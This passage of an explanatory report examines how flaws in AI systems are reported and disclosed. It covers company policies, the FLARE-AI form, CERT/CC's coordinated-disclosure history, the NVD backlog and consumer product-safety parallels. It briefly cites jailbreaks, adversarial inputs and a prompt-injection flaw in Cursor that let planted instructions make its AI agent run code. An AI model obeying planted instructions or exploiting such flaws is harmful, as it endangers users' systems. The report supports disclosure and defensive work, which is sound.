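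A policy that does not mention AI may still cover AI flaws in practice, but a researcher cannot know this in advance. Piao and colleagues counted 115 vendors with such policies. One of them, Cursor, had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code by planting instructions for its AI agent. Even a report that reaches the right place can achieve little. When an earlier research team told several companies that one imperceptible character could disrupt their language models, it received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

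Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. A share of incidents can't be compared directly with a share of vendors, and the database overrepresents failures that interest journalists. Even so, few companies accept reports about the kinds of failure that the public hears about most.

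### Channels outside the companies

Several outside bodies accept reports about any company's AI system. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public collection of flaws and harms, sorted under security, ethics and performance. The non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and has a form for organisations to share incidents. Mozilla's 0DIN is a bounty platform for AI flaws, and it coordinates between the finder and the companies affected.

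HackerOne and Bugcrowd mainly run reporting programmes for individual companies. Anthropic uses HackerOne, and OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, which also handles triage. Both platforms have added AI categories to their lists of vulnerability types, so a researcher can report an AI flaw even to a customer whose policy doesn't mention such flaws, though the customer may not accept the report.

The researcher could report the jailbreak to AVID, 0DIN or CERT/CC, which all accept flaws that have not yet caused harm. MITRE's form and the form from the US agency CISA that Longpre and colleagues examined are both for incidents, so the jailbreak might not qualify for either until somebody had used it.

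### The 2025 proposals

At a workshop in 2024, researchers called for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a paper by 34 authors, developed the idea the following year. Longpre and Appel, two of its lead authors, summarise its three proposals.

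Researchers would use a standard AI Flaw Report and a checklist for doing the research responsibly. The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy the flaw violates and include tags for triage. For flaws in a model's output, it should also state how often the failure occurs. Because AI models can respond differently to the same prompt, a developer learns more from "30 successes in 100 attempts" than from one screenshot.

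Longpre and Appel want developers to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and set up proper reporting programmes. They consider an email address inadequate, because a reporter should be able to discuss the flaw anonymously with the company while it works on a fix. They want the programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

The third proposal, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would route reports and, for sensitive flaws, decide how long to delay publication and help handle requests for more time. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) endorse a system in which developers subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models. Researchers would then not have to work out whom to tell, as long as someone applied the right tags.

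HackerOne and Bugcrowd both supported the proposals. Cohen and Sherrets wrote in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne had taken part in the workshop. Bugcrowd called the proposed centre "a brilliant idea". Both companies host reporting programmes, so they would probably benefit if more AI developers started one.

Some of the same researchers had already tried a form of coordinated reporting at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received a description of what a model was supposed to do, then submitted statistical evidence of where it fell short. An independent panel settled disputes about whether a flaw was valid. Software security has less need for such a panel because it is usually easier to tell whether an attack has succeeded than whether a model fails often enough to count as flawed.

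### Twelve reporting systems compared

The group next worked on FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting form. Its designers presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Before building it, they surveyed 12 of the most discussed reporting systems. They compared each system's rules, such as what it accepts and whether it shares reports, and then went through the forms field by field. They examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. One of the 12, from the OECD, is a proposed reporting framework with no public submission form.

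| Reporting system | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, content | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, security (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
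| AVID | Any | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| 0DIN | Any | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Any | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | Any | 7 | 29 | No |

To report the jailbreak to the three developers, using the security form for OpenAI, and then to CERT/CC, AVID and 0DIN, the researcher would have to fill in at least 45 fields across six forms, often with the same information.

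Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, while nine have a route to public disclosure and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Those eight include programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the count doesn't measure how often companies use these processes, and reports rarely seem to reach competitors.

Longpre and colleagues identify five problems, one of which is that people do not know the reporting channels exist. Many AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Another problem is that it is hard to tell what each reporting system accepts, partly because the systems classify flaws and harms in incompatible ways. Google, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three in its main programme.

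The forms also often omit details that developers need. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in many versions, and people can use it through its website, a programming interface or another company's product. If a report says only "Claude", the developer can't tell which version was involved or how the person accessed it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or plans to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

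The fourth problem is poor coordination after a report arrives, including the lack of a common format that software can read. The fifth is that few systems offer guidance on material that is illegal even to possess. The researchers were designing an alternative when they ran the survey, so they had an incentive to find fault. However, anyone can check their field counts against the forms.

### What reporters and recipients wanted

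Between June and August 2025, the designers showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, and nine people came from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers tested the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

People who file reports wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would put others off. Companies wanted more detail, including the exact model version, a way to find the conversation in their logs, and the reporter's country, which can affect the company's legal duties. The designers kept the required part short and made most of the detail optional, which makes reports easier to file but lets a hurried reporter leave out the information a developer needs most.

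Other requests conflicted too. Recipients preferred fixed categories, which software can sort, while reporters wanted to describe new kinds of flaw in their own words, so the form allows both. Anonymity protects reporters but makes it hard to ask them follow-up questions, so the designers made contact details optional and explained why giving them might help. Security specialists asked for compatibility with established systems such as CVE, but ordinary users needed plain language and definitions of any technical terms.

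Some fields required information that reporters could not know. For example, an outsider can rarely tell whether a failure came from a closed model's training data or its hidden instructions. The academics also pointed out that one severity rating was not enough. A chatbot's flattery might do little harm to one user but a lot across society, so FLARE-AI now has separate ratings for individuals and society. The heading "Policy violations" seemed to suggest that the reporter had done something wrong, so it became "Potential policy violations".

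All 49 experts came from organisations, most of them in North America and Europe. FLARE-AI is also for ordinary users, who may struggle with different parts of the form.

### From one form to many recipients

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact.

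The other two answers determine the type of report. The researcher would answer that the jailbreak has caused no harm but a malicious person could use it, so this is a vulnerability report. If someone had already used it to cause harm, it would be a security incident. Harm without a malicious actor is a real-world incident, and a flaw that involves neither harm nor a malicious actor is a hazard.

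The software then displays only the fields relevant to that type. The researcher must complete six and can complete up to 30 to give more detail. When the researcher selects the affected models, the software shows links to the developers' usage policies to help identify the rule that the jailbreak violates. The researcher can also add evidence, steps for reproducing the flaw and any plans to publish.

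FLARE-AI produces a file in JSON-LD, a structured format that labels each piece of information so that other software can interpret it. A company's system could read the model's name and send the report to the right team without anyone retyping it. FLARE-AI can also convert reports to other formats, including the one CERT/CC uses.

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report's contents. For the jailbreak, these would include the developers of the selected models and suitable coordinators and databases. The researcher can change the selection, or download the file without sending it to anyone. By default, the software keeps no copy on its servers.

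This design gives reporters control and avoids a central store of unfixed flaws. It also means that FLARE-AI is not the Disclosure Coordination Center that the 2025 paper proposed. Without a central case file, nobody at FLARE-AI can readily follow a flaw until it is fixed, agree a publication date with several companies or chase one that has not replied. A coordinator that receives the report has to do that work. FLARE-AI can suggest recipients, but it cannot test the jailbreak on their models, so the researcher may still not know which other developers are affected.

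### Which organisations have agreed to take part

The FLARE-AI paper says several organisations have committed to integrating with the system, and names CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators. Advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to process the reports it generates. When the site launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports to only "a few organizations", which they did not name.

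Carnegie Mellon University lists VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform, among the routes that FLARE-AI connects to. CERT/CC specialists will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. For now, a researcher could complete one form instead of six but might still have to send the file to other recipients manually, and some of them might require their own forms.

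Tests of FLARE-AI with security researchers exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. The designers have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination than existing systems, and list all three as future research. The launch post invited readers to send a "first test report" but gave no usage figures, and the team does not appear to have published any since.

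If FLARE-AI becomes popular, recipients may have trouble keeping up. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that reporting schemes can attract large numbers of reports, many of them about minor issues. Bug bounty programmes were having this problem that summer. GitHub split its programme into public and private parts after a surge of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings filled its review queue, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026).

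A worthless report sent to 12 organisations wastes the time of 12 triage teams. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI worried about reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt, and suggested using software that recognises similar meanings. But FLARE-AI cannot compare new reports with ones it has not kept, so each recipient would have to find the duplicates itself.

Other organisations are considering more centralised systems. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, invited comments on SAFE, a proposed platform for exchanging information about AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of the flaws.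 Such a database would make duplicates and recurring flaws easier to spot. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers, so the database would also need strong protection.

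## What have computer emergency response teams achieved, and where did they fail?

Designers of reporting systems for AI flaws have borrowed heavily from software security, where CERT/CC passes reports between researchers and vendors (the companies that make or sell software). CERT/CC helped establish coordinated disclosure, which most vendors and researchers now accept. But it has never been able to make a vendor fix anything, and it handles only a small share of known software flaws.

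### A response team without powers

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines, hit about 6,000 computers on the then-small internet. No organisation was in charge of the response. National Academies Press' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* credits an informal network of users with managing and resolving the incident. William Scherlis, of the US defence research agency DARPA, wrote to its head proposing a permanent "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), twelve days after the worm a senior DARPA official ran into Larry Druffel, head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and they agreed to start a team there under another name.

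DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house, because the internet joined so many kinds of machine and network. The new team, CERT/CC, would build contacts among technical experts, site managers, companies and investigators, and connect them in an emergency. It would also be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The announcement does not mention any authority over vendors. CERT/CC could tell a company about a flaw, but the company decided whether to write a patch.

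DARPA meant the team to be a prototype, and others followed, such as JPCERT/CC in Japan. The US government ran a separate body, US-CERT, from 2003 until CISA took over its work in 2018.

### Reports went in and little came out

In its early years CERT/CC checked the reports it received, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) wrote in *Crypto-Gram*, a security newsletter, that vendors had no reason to hurry because they knew that nothing would be published until they had a fix. He added that many flaws went unfixed for years and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

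Other security specialists complained that CERT/CC kept too much to itself. In a 1994 message to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws, Gene Spafford of Purdue University wrote that it had failed to share information even with other response teams. The engineer Paul Vixie had defended it on the same list two days earlier, arguing that CERT/CC did a good service if it managed to tell vendors about a flaw before everybody knew. But he also wrote that, in the usual course of events, "some vendors get a binary patch together; others ignore it".

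In 1999, one of CERT/CC's criteria for issuing an advisory, its main kind of public warning, was still that a patch or workaround existed, according to a USENIX article (1999). By then it also published less formal notes on vulnerabilities.

Frustrated researchers had meanwhile begun to publish flaws themselves, often with full technical details, a practice known as full disclosure. Schneier thought this had led the industry to fix vulnerabilities instead of belittling them. Opponents of full disclosure, including Microsoft's Scott Culp, pointed to attacks such as the Code Red worm, which exploited a flaw that researchers had already demonstrated in public.

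In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise policy of publishing every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Shawn Hernan of its vulnerability team announced the policy on Bugtraq. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, the working code that attackers could use.

The current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline and explains why. CERT/CC considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. But if it kept unfixed flaws secret, the people who found them would often feel they had to publish to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore has to satisfy researchers as well as push vendors, because researchers can always publish without CERT/CC.

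### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical case goes through these steps, which CERT/CC sets out in its policy and in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*:

1. A researcher reports a flaw and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.
3. It contacts the vendor and passes on the researcher's name, unless the researcher has asked it not to.
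4. It plans to publish 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor, or on another date that it negotiates.
5. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps to develop and test a patch where necessary. It also alerts "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the flawed component.
6. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC sends a reminder, warns the downstream vendors and publishes anyway.
7. The public note credits the researcher and includes any statement from the vendor, even one that disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

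CERT/CC will probably publish a flaw before the deadline if attackers are already using it, since secrecy then mostly keeps the victims uninformed. It allows more time if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

A silent vendor therefore loses control over the timing but faces no penalty. Its customers learn that the product is unsafe and may learn how to protect themselves, as happened with the AI agent MS-Agent. Some of CERT/CC's advice could drive customers away from a vendor. In 2004 it told people to "use a different browser" because of a flaw in the most popular one. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes that step as controversial. The pressure is weaker on a company whose customers do not read security notes or cannot easily switch.

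Coordination also requires telling people about a flaw before a fix exists, and each additional recipient might leak it. In March 2003 an anonymous member of a mailing list posted three unpublished advisories, copied from advance versions that CERT/CC had shared with selected vendors (Fisher, 2003, *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process*). Researchers were already annoyed that CERT/CC gave some paying organisations early warnings.

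### Does disclosure speed up patches?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010). It combined early-2000s records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information company. It measured how long vendors took to patch each flaw, and compared periods when the flaw was secret with periods when it was public. If somebody disclosed a flaw before the vendor had patched it, the flaw counted as secret until the disclosure and public afterward.

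Disclosure made vendors that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day. For example, if vendors patched 2% of the remaining secret flaws each day, half of the flaws would have a patch after about 34 days. If disclosure raised the daily rate to 5%, half would have one after about 14 days.

The study also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. This may reflect CERT/CC's influence, or CERT/CC may have picked flaws that vendors would have taken seriously anyway.

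The same kind of selection makes the main result hard to confirm. The researchers shared their data, and a reanalysis on the programming blog Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), began with a simple plot of how long flaws went unpatched. Public flaws stayed unpatched longer than secret ones in this plot, the opposite of what we would expect if disclosure speeds up patches. A plausible explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

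The blog then fitted a statistical model that allowed for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that patches took about 35% longer on average when a flaw was secret, with a much bigger difference for minor flaws than for severe ones. This probably doesn't support the original study, because the coefficient for secret flaws is positive, which in this type of model normally means that patches came sooner. The model also fits the data poorly. The reanalysis illustrates how much depends on the adjustments, but its 35% figure should not count for or against Arora and colleagues' estimate.

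Even if that estimate is right, it does not isolate the effect of CERT/CC's deadline. The blog's data cover 2001 to 2003, when the 45-day policy was already in force, so vendors expected CERT/CC to publish many of the "secret" flaws. A comparison with flaws that would never have been published might have shown a larger effect. The data are also more than 20 years old, and faster patches protect only the users who install them.

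When a flaw affects several vendors, the speed of the slowest matters too. Sridhar, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, cite earlier research in which vendors released patches 1.64 times faster for shared flaws than for flaws in one vendor's product, which the researchers attributed to competition. But Lin, Hassan and Adams found a median gap of 35 days between the first and last patches for one group of shared flaws, and some gaps exceeded a year. During that gap, an attacker can study the first vendor's patch to work out how to attack customers of the vendors that haven't released one. A coordinator can ask the vendors to release their patches together, but it cannot force them to.

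### A shrinking share of the work

Sridhar and colleagues analysed the dates and recipients, but not the contents, of 434,000 emails that passed through CERT/CC. The emails show how much work coordination takes. In the first year of a case, CERT/CC sent about 20% more emails for every additional vendor affected. One 2014 case, involving errors in how products implemented an encryption standard, generated more than 27,000 emails. Software could diagnose those errors automatically, but people did most of the coordination by hand.

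Until 2006, CERT/CC tried to document every known vulnerability. It then became selective, because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had taken over that job. It now prioritizes flaws that affect several vendors, safety, critical infrastructure or national security, and industries that are new to vulnerability reports. Many large vendors have their own security teams and need less help.

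Sridhar and colleagues found that CERT/CC coordinated 5.8% of the vulnerabilities that the NVD released in 2012 but only 0.2% of those from 2019. The share fell partly because the number of NVD entries roughly tripled, but the number of coordinated vulnerabilities also fell, from about 307 to about 35, based on the study's percentages and totals. The 2019 figure may be somewhat low because CERT/CC staff often add the identifying numbers to cases later.

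Although CERT/CC is selective, it can be valuable if it takes the cases that nobody else can handle. By 2019, each additional vendor involved in a flaw raised by about a quarter the odds that CERT/CC would coordinate the response. But most people who find a flaw can't count on CERT/CC's help.

### One name for each flaw

CERT/CC could stop documenting everything partly because the software industry shared a numbering system, CVE, which MITRE launched in 1999. Before that, a vendor, a researcher and a maker of scanning tools might each describe the same flaw in different words, and a customer could not easily tell whether there was one problem or three. Customers can use a CVE number to match a warning to the patch that fixes it, and researchers can use the numbers to count flaws and notice when a new report repeats an old one.

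More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign CVE numbers. Many are vendors, which usually number the flaws in their own products. When CERT/CC coordinates a case, it lets these vendors assign the number, but it assigns one itself if no affected vendor is an authority or if the responsible authority declines. A vendor therefore can't keep a flaw out of the system by refusing to number it.

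A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, has traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products to each entry. Security teams use these details to decide which flaws to patch first.

NIST could not keep up with submissions to the NVD even before the surge of AI-assisted reports in 2026. They rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and a backlog had been growing since early 2024. NIST staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but there were 48,171 new CVE entries that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

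On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw it lists. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical" software, such as programs with special privileges or control over a network (AlgeriaTech, 2026). NIST still lists the rest, but does not plan to analyse them soon. It also moved its unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, except for known exploited flaws. It no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the authority that submitted a flaw has already supplied one.

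The change makes sense if most flaws are never exploited, but flaws outside NIST's three groups can still be serious. A small business using a program that the federal government does not use would have to rely on the vendor to judge the severity of flaws in its own product. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, but they would first have to suspect that a flaw matters.

### The flood of AI-assisted reports

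AI models made it much easier to find flaws, or to produce text that looked like a report of one. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers that year, which one of its staff believed was a record for any authority that issues them. CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time.

GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that many AI-generated reports were inaccurate in the first four months of the year, but that better models had since produced mostly valid ones. The remaining bad reports were harder to spot. Some were so convincing that developers might find it quicker to change the code than to work out whether anything was wrong with it.

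At an online forum in July, summarised by the CVE Program (2026), participants complained of duplicate reports and of reports too long to assess quickly. Companies were also receiving outside reports of flaws they had found months earlier. AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it was unclear who should assign a CVE number, let alone write a patch.

Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher, argued at the forum against treating the growth as a catastrophe. CVE is a naming system, and the number of entries has grown partly because more organisations are looking for flaws and recording them. Only a small fraction of the entries need urgent action. A higher count need not mean more danger, but somebody still has to read every report to find the urgent ones. Katie Noble, who sits on the CVE Program's board, told a conference in August that she did not think the program could keep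 up. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which funds the program, expected it to "find a way to scale".

The program has since given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software. This does not give anyone a way to number flaws in the behaviour of the models themselves.

### From software to AI

In August 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, launched an AI Security Incident Response Team for systems used by defence and national security organisations, and the team was fully running by October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports the first lessons that the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described at a conference that year. They concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities,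 that they occur throughout a system, and that existing security processes need to be extended to deal with them. But they found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and that good tools for finding AI vulnerabilities did not yet exist. McIlvenny expected that at least 20% of the team's structure would need to change.

Conventional disclosure suits security flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as the poisoned branch names in Codex and the Hugging Face library's writing of outside code to disk. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that flaws in a machine learning model itself present distinct challenges, and later experience mostly supports this.

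It is hard to check whether a fix to an AI model has worked, because the model's answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose a jailbreak works in 30% of attempts, and the developer says it has fixed the problem. A coordinator tries the prompt five times, and the jailbreak fails each time. If the developer had changed nothing, this would still happen about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The coordinator needs nine unsuccessful attempts in a row to bring that figure below 5%. For a problem that occurs in 1% of attempts, it needs about 300 attempts in a row without the problem.

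Versions are harder to track for AI models than for ordinary software. A CVE entry can list the affected versions of a program, and customers can check which one they have. Many AI models run on the developer's own computers, so a fix can reach everyone at once, as CERT/CC's guide notes of online services in general. But the developer can also change a model's behaviour without giving it a new version number, and an outsider may then be unable to go back to the flawed model to check a report, or to tell whether a later update has brought the flaw back.

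A 45-day deadline puts pressure only on someone who can act before it expires, and sometimes no patch exists and no particular company is responsible. CERT/CC faced this problem when it published a note on classifiers, models that sort images or other data into categories. An attacker can use carefully altered input to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model in small steps. In its guide, CERT/CC asks whom it should have told. The researchers who devised the method could not repair the products that used it, and nobody had a list of those products.

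CSET's *Securing AI* suggests that disclosures about machine learning should focus more on informing users than on informing vendors. A hospital that can't get a patch can still restrict what a model does or have a person check its output. CSET also wants disclosures to include working attacks, because users often adapt models to their own needs and may have to try an attack to find out whether their version is vulnerable. This conflicts with CERT/CC's long-standing refusal to publish exploits. A coordinator could share a working attack privately with known users, though the 2003 leak shows that such material may not stay private.

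Many AI failures also have no attacker. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that allows a breach of a security policy, which covers a stolen password but not a recruiting tool that marks down women. Carnegie Mellon University can receive reports of such failures through FLARE-AI, but experience with security flaws is of limited help in judging them. A single working attack can prove that a stranger can read private files, but to show that a recruiting tool discriminates, an investigator has to compare its decisions about many applicants, and the employer or developer usually holds those records.

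## What do consumer product safety bodies show?

Product safety regulators have decades of experience with failures that nobody causes on purpose and that first appear as scattered injuries. Two American cases, one involving tyres and the other a baby sleeper, suggest that evidence of danger is rarely enough to get a product off the market. In both, someone outside the manufacturer had the evidence early, but the product was recalled only after a news organisation named it and linked it to deaths.

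### How the CPSC learns of injuries

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, regulates thousands of types of product used in homes and schools. CPSC staff look for injuries in news stories, death certificates, consumer complaints and medical records. Their best statistics come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects records from a sample of hospital emergency departments.

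CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes a probability sample of about 100 hospitals, chosen to represent more than 5,000. In July 2026, CPSC (2026) reported that participation had fallen to roughly 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states. Statisticians group the country's hospitals by location and emergency department size, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and sample from each group.

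Suppose one group contains 1,000 hospitals and 20 of them are in the sample, so each represents 50 hospitals. If the 20 treat 12 people hurt by ladders, the estimate for the group is 600 people, and adding up the estimates for all the groups gives a national figure. This works because hospitals record injuries whether or not the patient wants to complain.

The estimates cover injuries "associated with (but not necessarily caused by)" a product, so they include falls from ladders that had no defect. They are also poor at detecting rare hazards. Seventy hospitals are about 1.4% of the total, so if a product sends 200 people a year to emergency departments nationwide, the sample might include about three of them. Emergency records often omit the brand, and the CPSC follows up with victims or their families in less than 1% of cases, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration softens demand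 for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

Companies usually know which brand was involved and often hear about injuries first. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act therefore requires them to tell the CPSC immediately if they learn that a product may have a dangerous defect, but some don't. The American Prospect (2025) recounts that Peloton received over 100 reports in 2018 and 2019 of its treadmills dragging adults, children and pets underneath. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, mostly for failing to report the problem promptly. The CPSC announced that another treadmill seller, Johnson Health Tech Trading, agreed to a penalty in 2026 for not immediately reporting a fall hazard.

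The public can report injuries and hazards on SaferProducts.gov, a website that the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened in 2011. A report must identify the product and its maker, and the CPSC publishes it with a warning that the agency does not guarantee the report's accuracy.

Like the entries in AI incident catalogues, these complaints can't support national estimates, because nobody knows what share of injured people complain. But they can show which brand of ladder to examine, and the hospital data often can't. AI has no established equivalent of the hospital sample.

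### When the CPSC may name a company

Section 6(b) of the same act restricts what the CPSC can publish about a company. The CPSC must normally give a manufacturer 15 days' notice before releasing information that would let the public identify it. The company can comment, and the CPSC must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. If the CPSC decides to publish over the company's objections, it must warn the company again, which leaves time to ask a court to block the release. The rules are stricter for reports that companies submit under section 15. The CPSC usually has to keep these reports confidential until the company agrees to publication or to a remedy, or until the CPSC begins formal proceedings. The CPSC can move faster if public health requires it.

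There is a reasonable case for these rules. A false accusation could ruin a small manufacturer, and companies may report more candidly if they do not expect the reports to appear in the news. But under them, families may keep using a dangerous product while lawyers negotiate the wording of a warning.

Congress exempted SaferProducts.gov from most of section 6(b). The CPSC sends a report to the manufacturer and normally publishes it ten business days later, along with any comment from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer argues that the report is materially inaccurate, the CPSC can take another five business days to consider the claim.

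One company stopped the CPSC from publishing a report about its product. A local government agency had submitted the report in 2011, attributing an infant's death to the product. The company disputed this and sued the CPSC under the name "Company Doe". In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the report was misleading, barred its publication and sealed most of the case. The public could not learn what the product was or check the judge's reasoning against the evidence.

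The CPSC dropped its appeal, but three consumer groups challenged the secrecy. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the sealing violated the public's right of access to the courts and that the company should not have been allowed to sue anonymously. The report stayed off the site. If the judge was right about the evidence, the law prevented an unfair accusation. The case also showed other manufacturers that it could make sense to litigate for years over a single report. Product testers outside government have no duty to consult manufacturers, but manufacturers have sued some of them for defamation.

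### The CPSC in late 2026

By law, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has five commissioners. President Trump dismissed three in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissals in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The two remaining commissioners voted to delegate nearly all the commission's authority to its chairman. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*, a lawyers' guide, noted that no court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal. One of the two left in August 2025, and the other, Peter Feldman, then served alone for about a year. Two new commissioners restored the quorum by 8 September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

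The CPSC has requested $135 million and 459 full-time staff for the 2027 financial year. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reported no further staff cuts in the request. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) calculates that the request is for 10% less money and 14% fewer staff than in 2025. The budget would also move the CPSC's functions into the health department, which the federation and more than 130 other groups oppose.

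Sources disagree about whether the CPSC still works. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that some former staff fear it is weaker than ever. The CPSC points to a record 542 recalls and warnings in a year, a 32% increase. The increase is evidence of activity, but it could also mean that more dangerous goods are on sale or that staff are choosing easier cases. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) praised the leadership and its new analytics centre, which offers AI tools to the agency's programmes, but the inspector general had not yet audited these changes.

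NEISS's replacement, NEISS-R, is due by early 2027 and would collect electronic records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026) says that the number of records would rise from about 400,000 to 2 million a year. A contractor, KONZA Health, would send the CPSC only the records that concern consumer products, and the CPSC would use AI to look for patterns.

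Privacy specialists and hospital leaders objected that KONZA would see patients' names and addresses. A presentation had told hospitals they were "required" to take part, but Feldman told Nextgov/FCW in August that participation was voluntary. The CPSC said few hospitals had declined but would not say how many had agreed.

Refusals matter because a sample represents the country only if the chosen hospitals take part or those that refuse are similar to those that accept. The CPSC also plans to include only hospitals connected to a particular federal health-data network. More records would make rare hazards easier to spot, but would not correct for systematic differences between the hospitals included and those left out.

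### Firestone: a warning that went into a file

In July 1998 a claims handler asked Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, to look into Firestone tyres that had lost their tread. Boyden found 20 cases going back to 1992 and emailed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars and tyres. NHTSA thanked Boyden, according to a case study from Auburn University. A State Farm spokesman confirmed the email to reporters two years later and said the insurer had also phoned NHTSA in mid-1999 about the growing number of claims (Insurance Journal, 2000).

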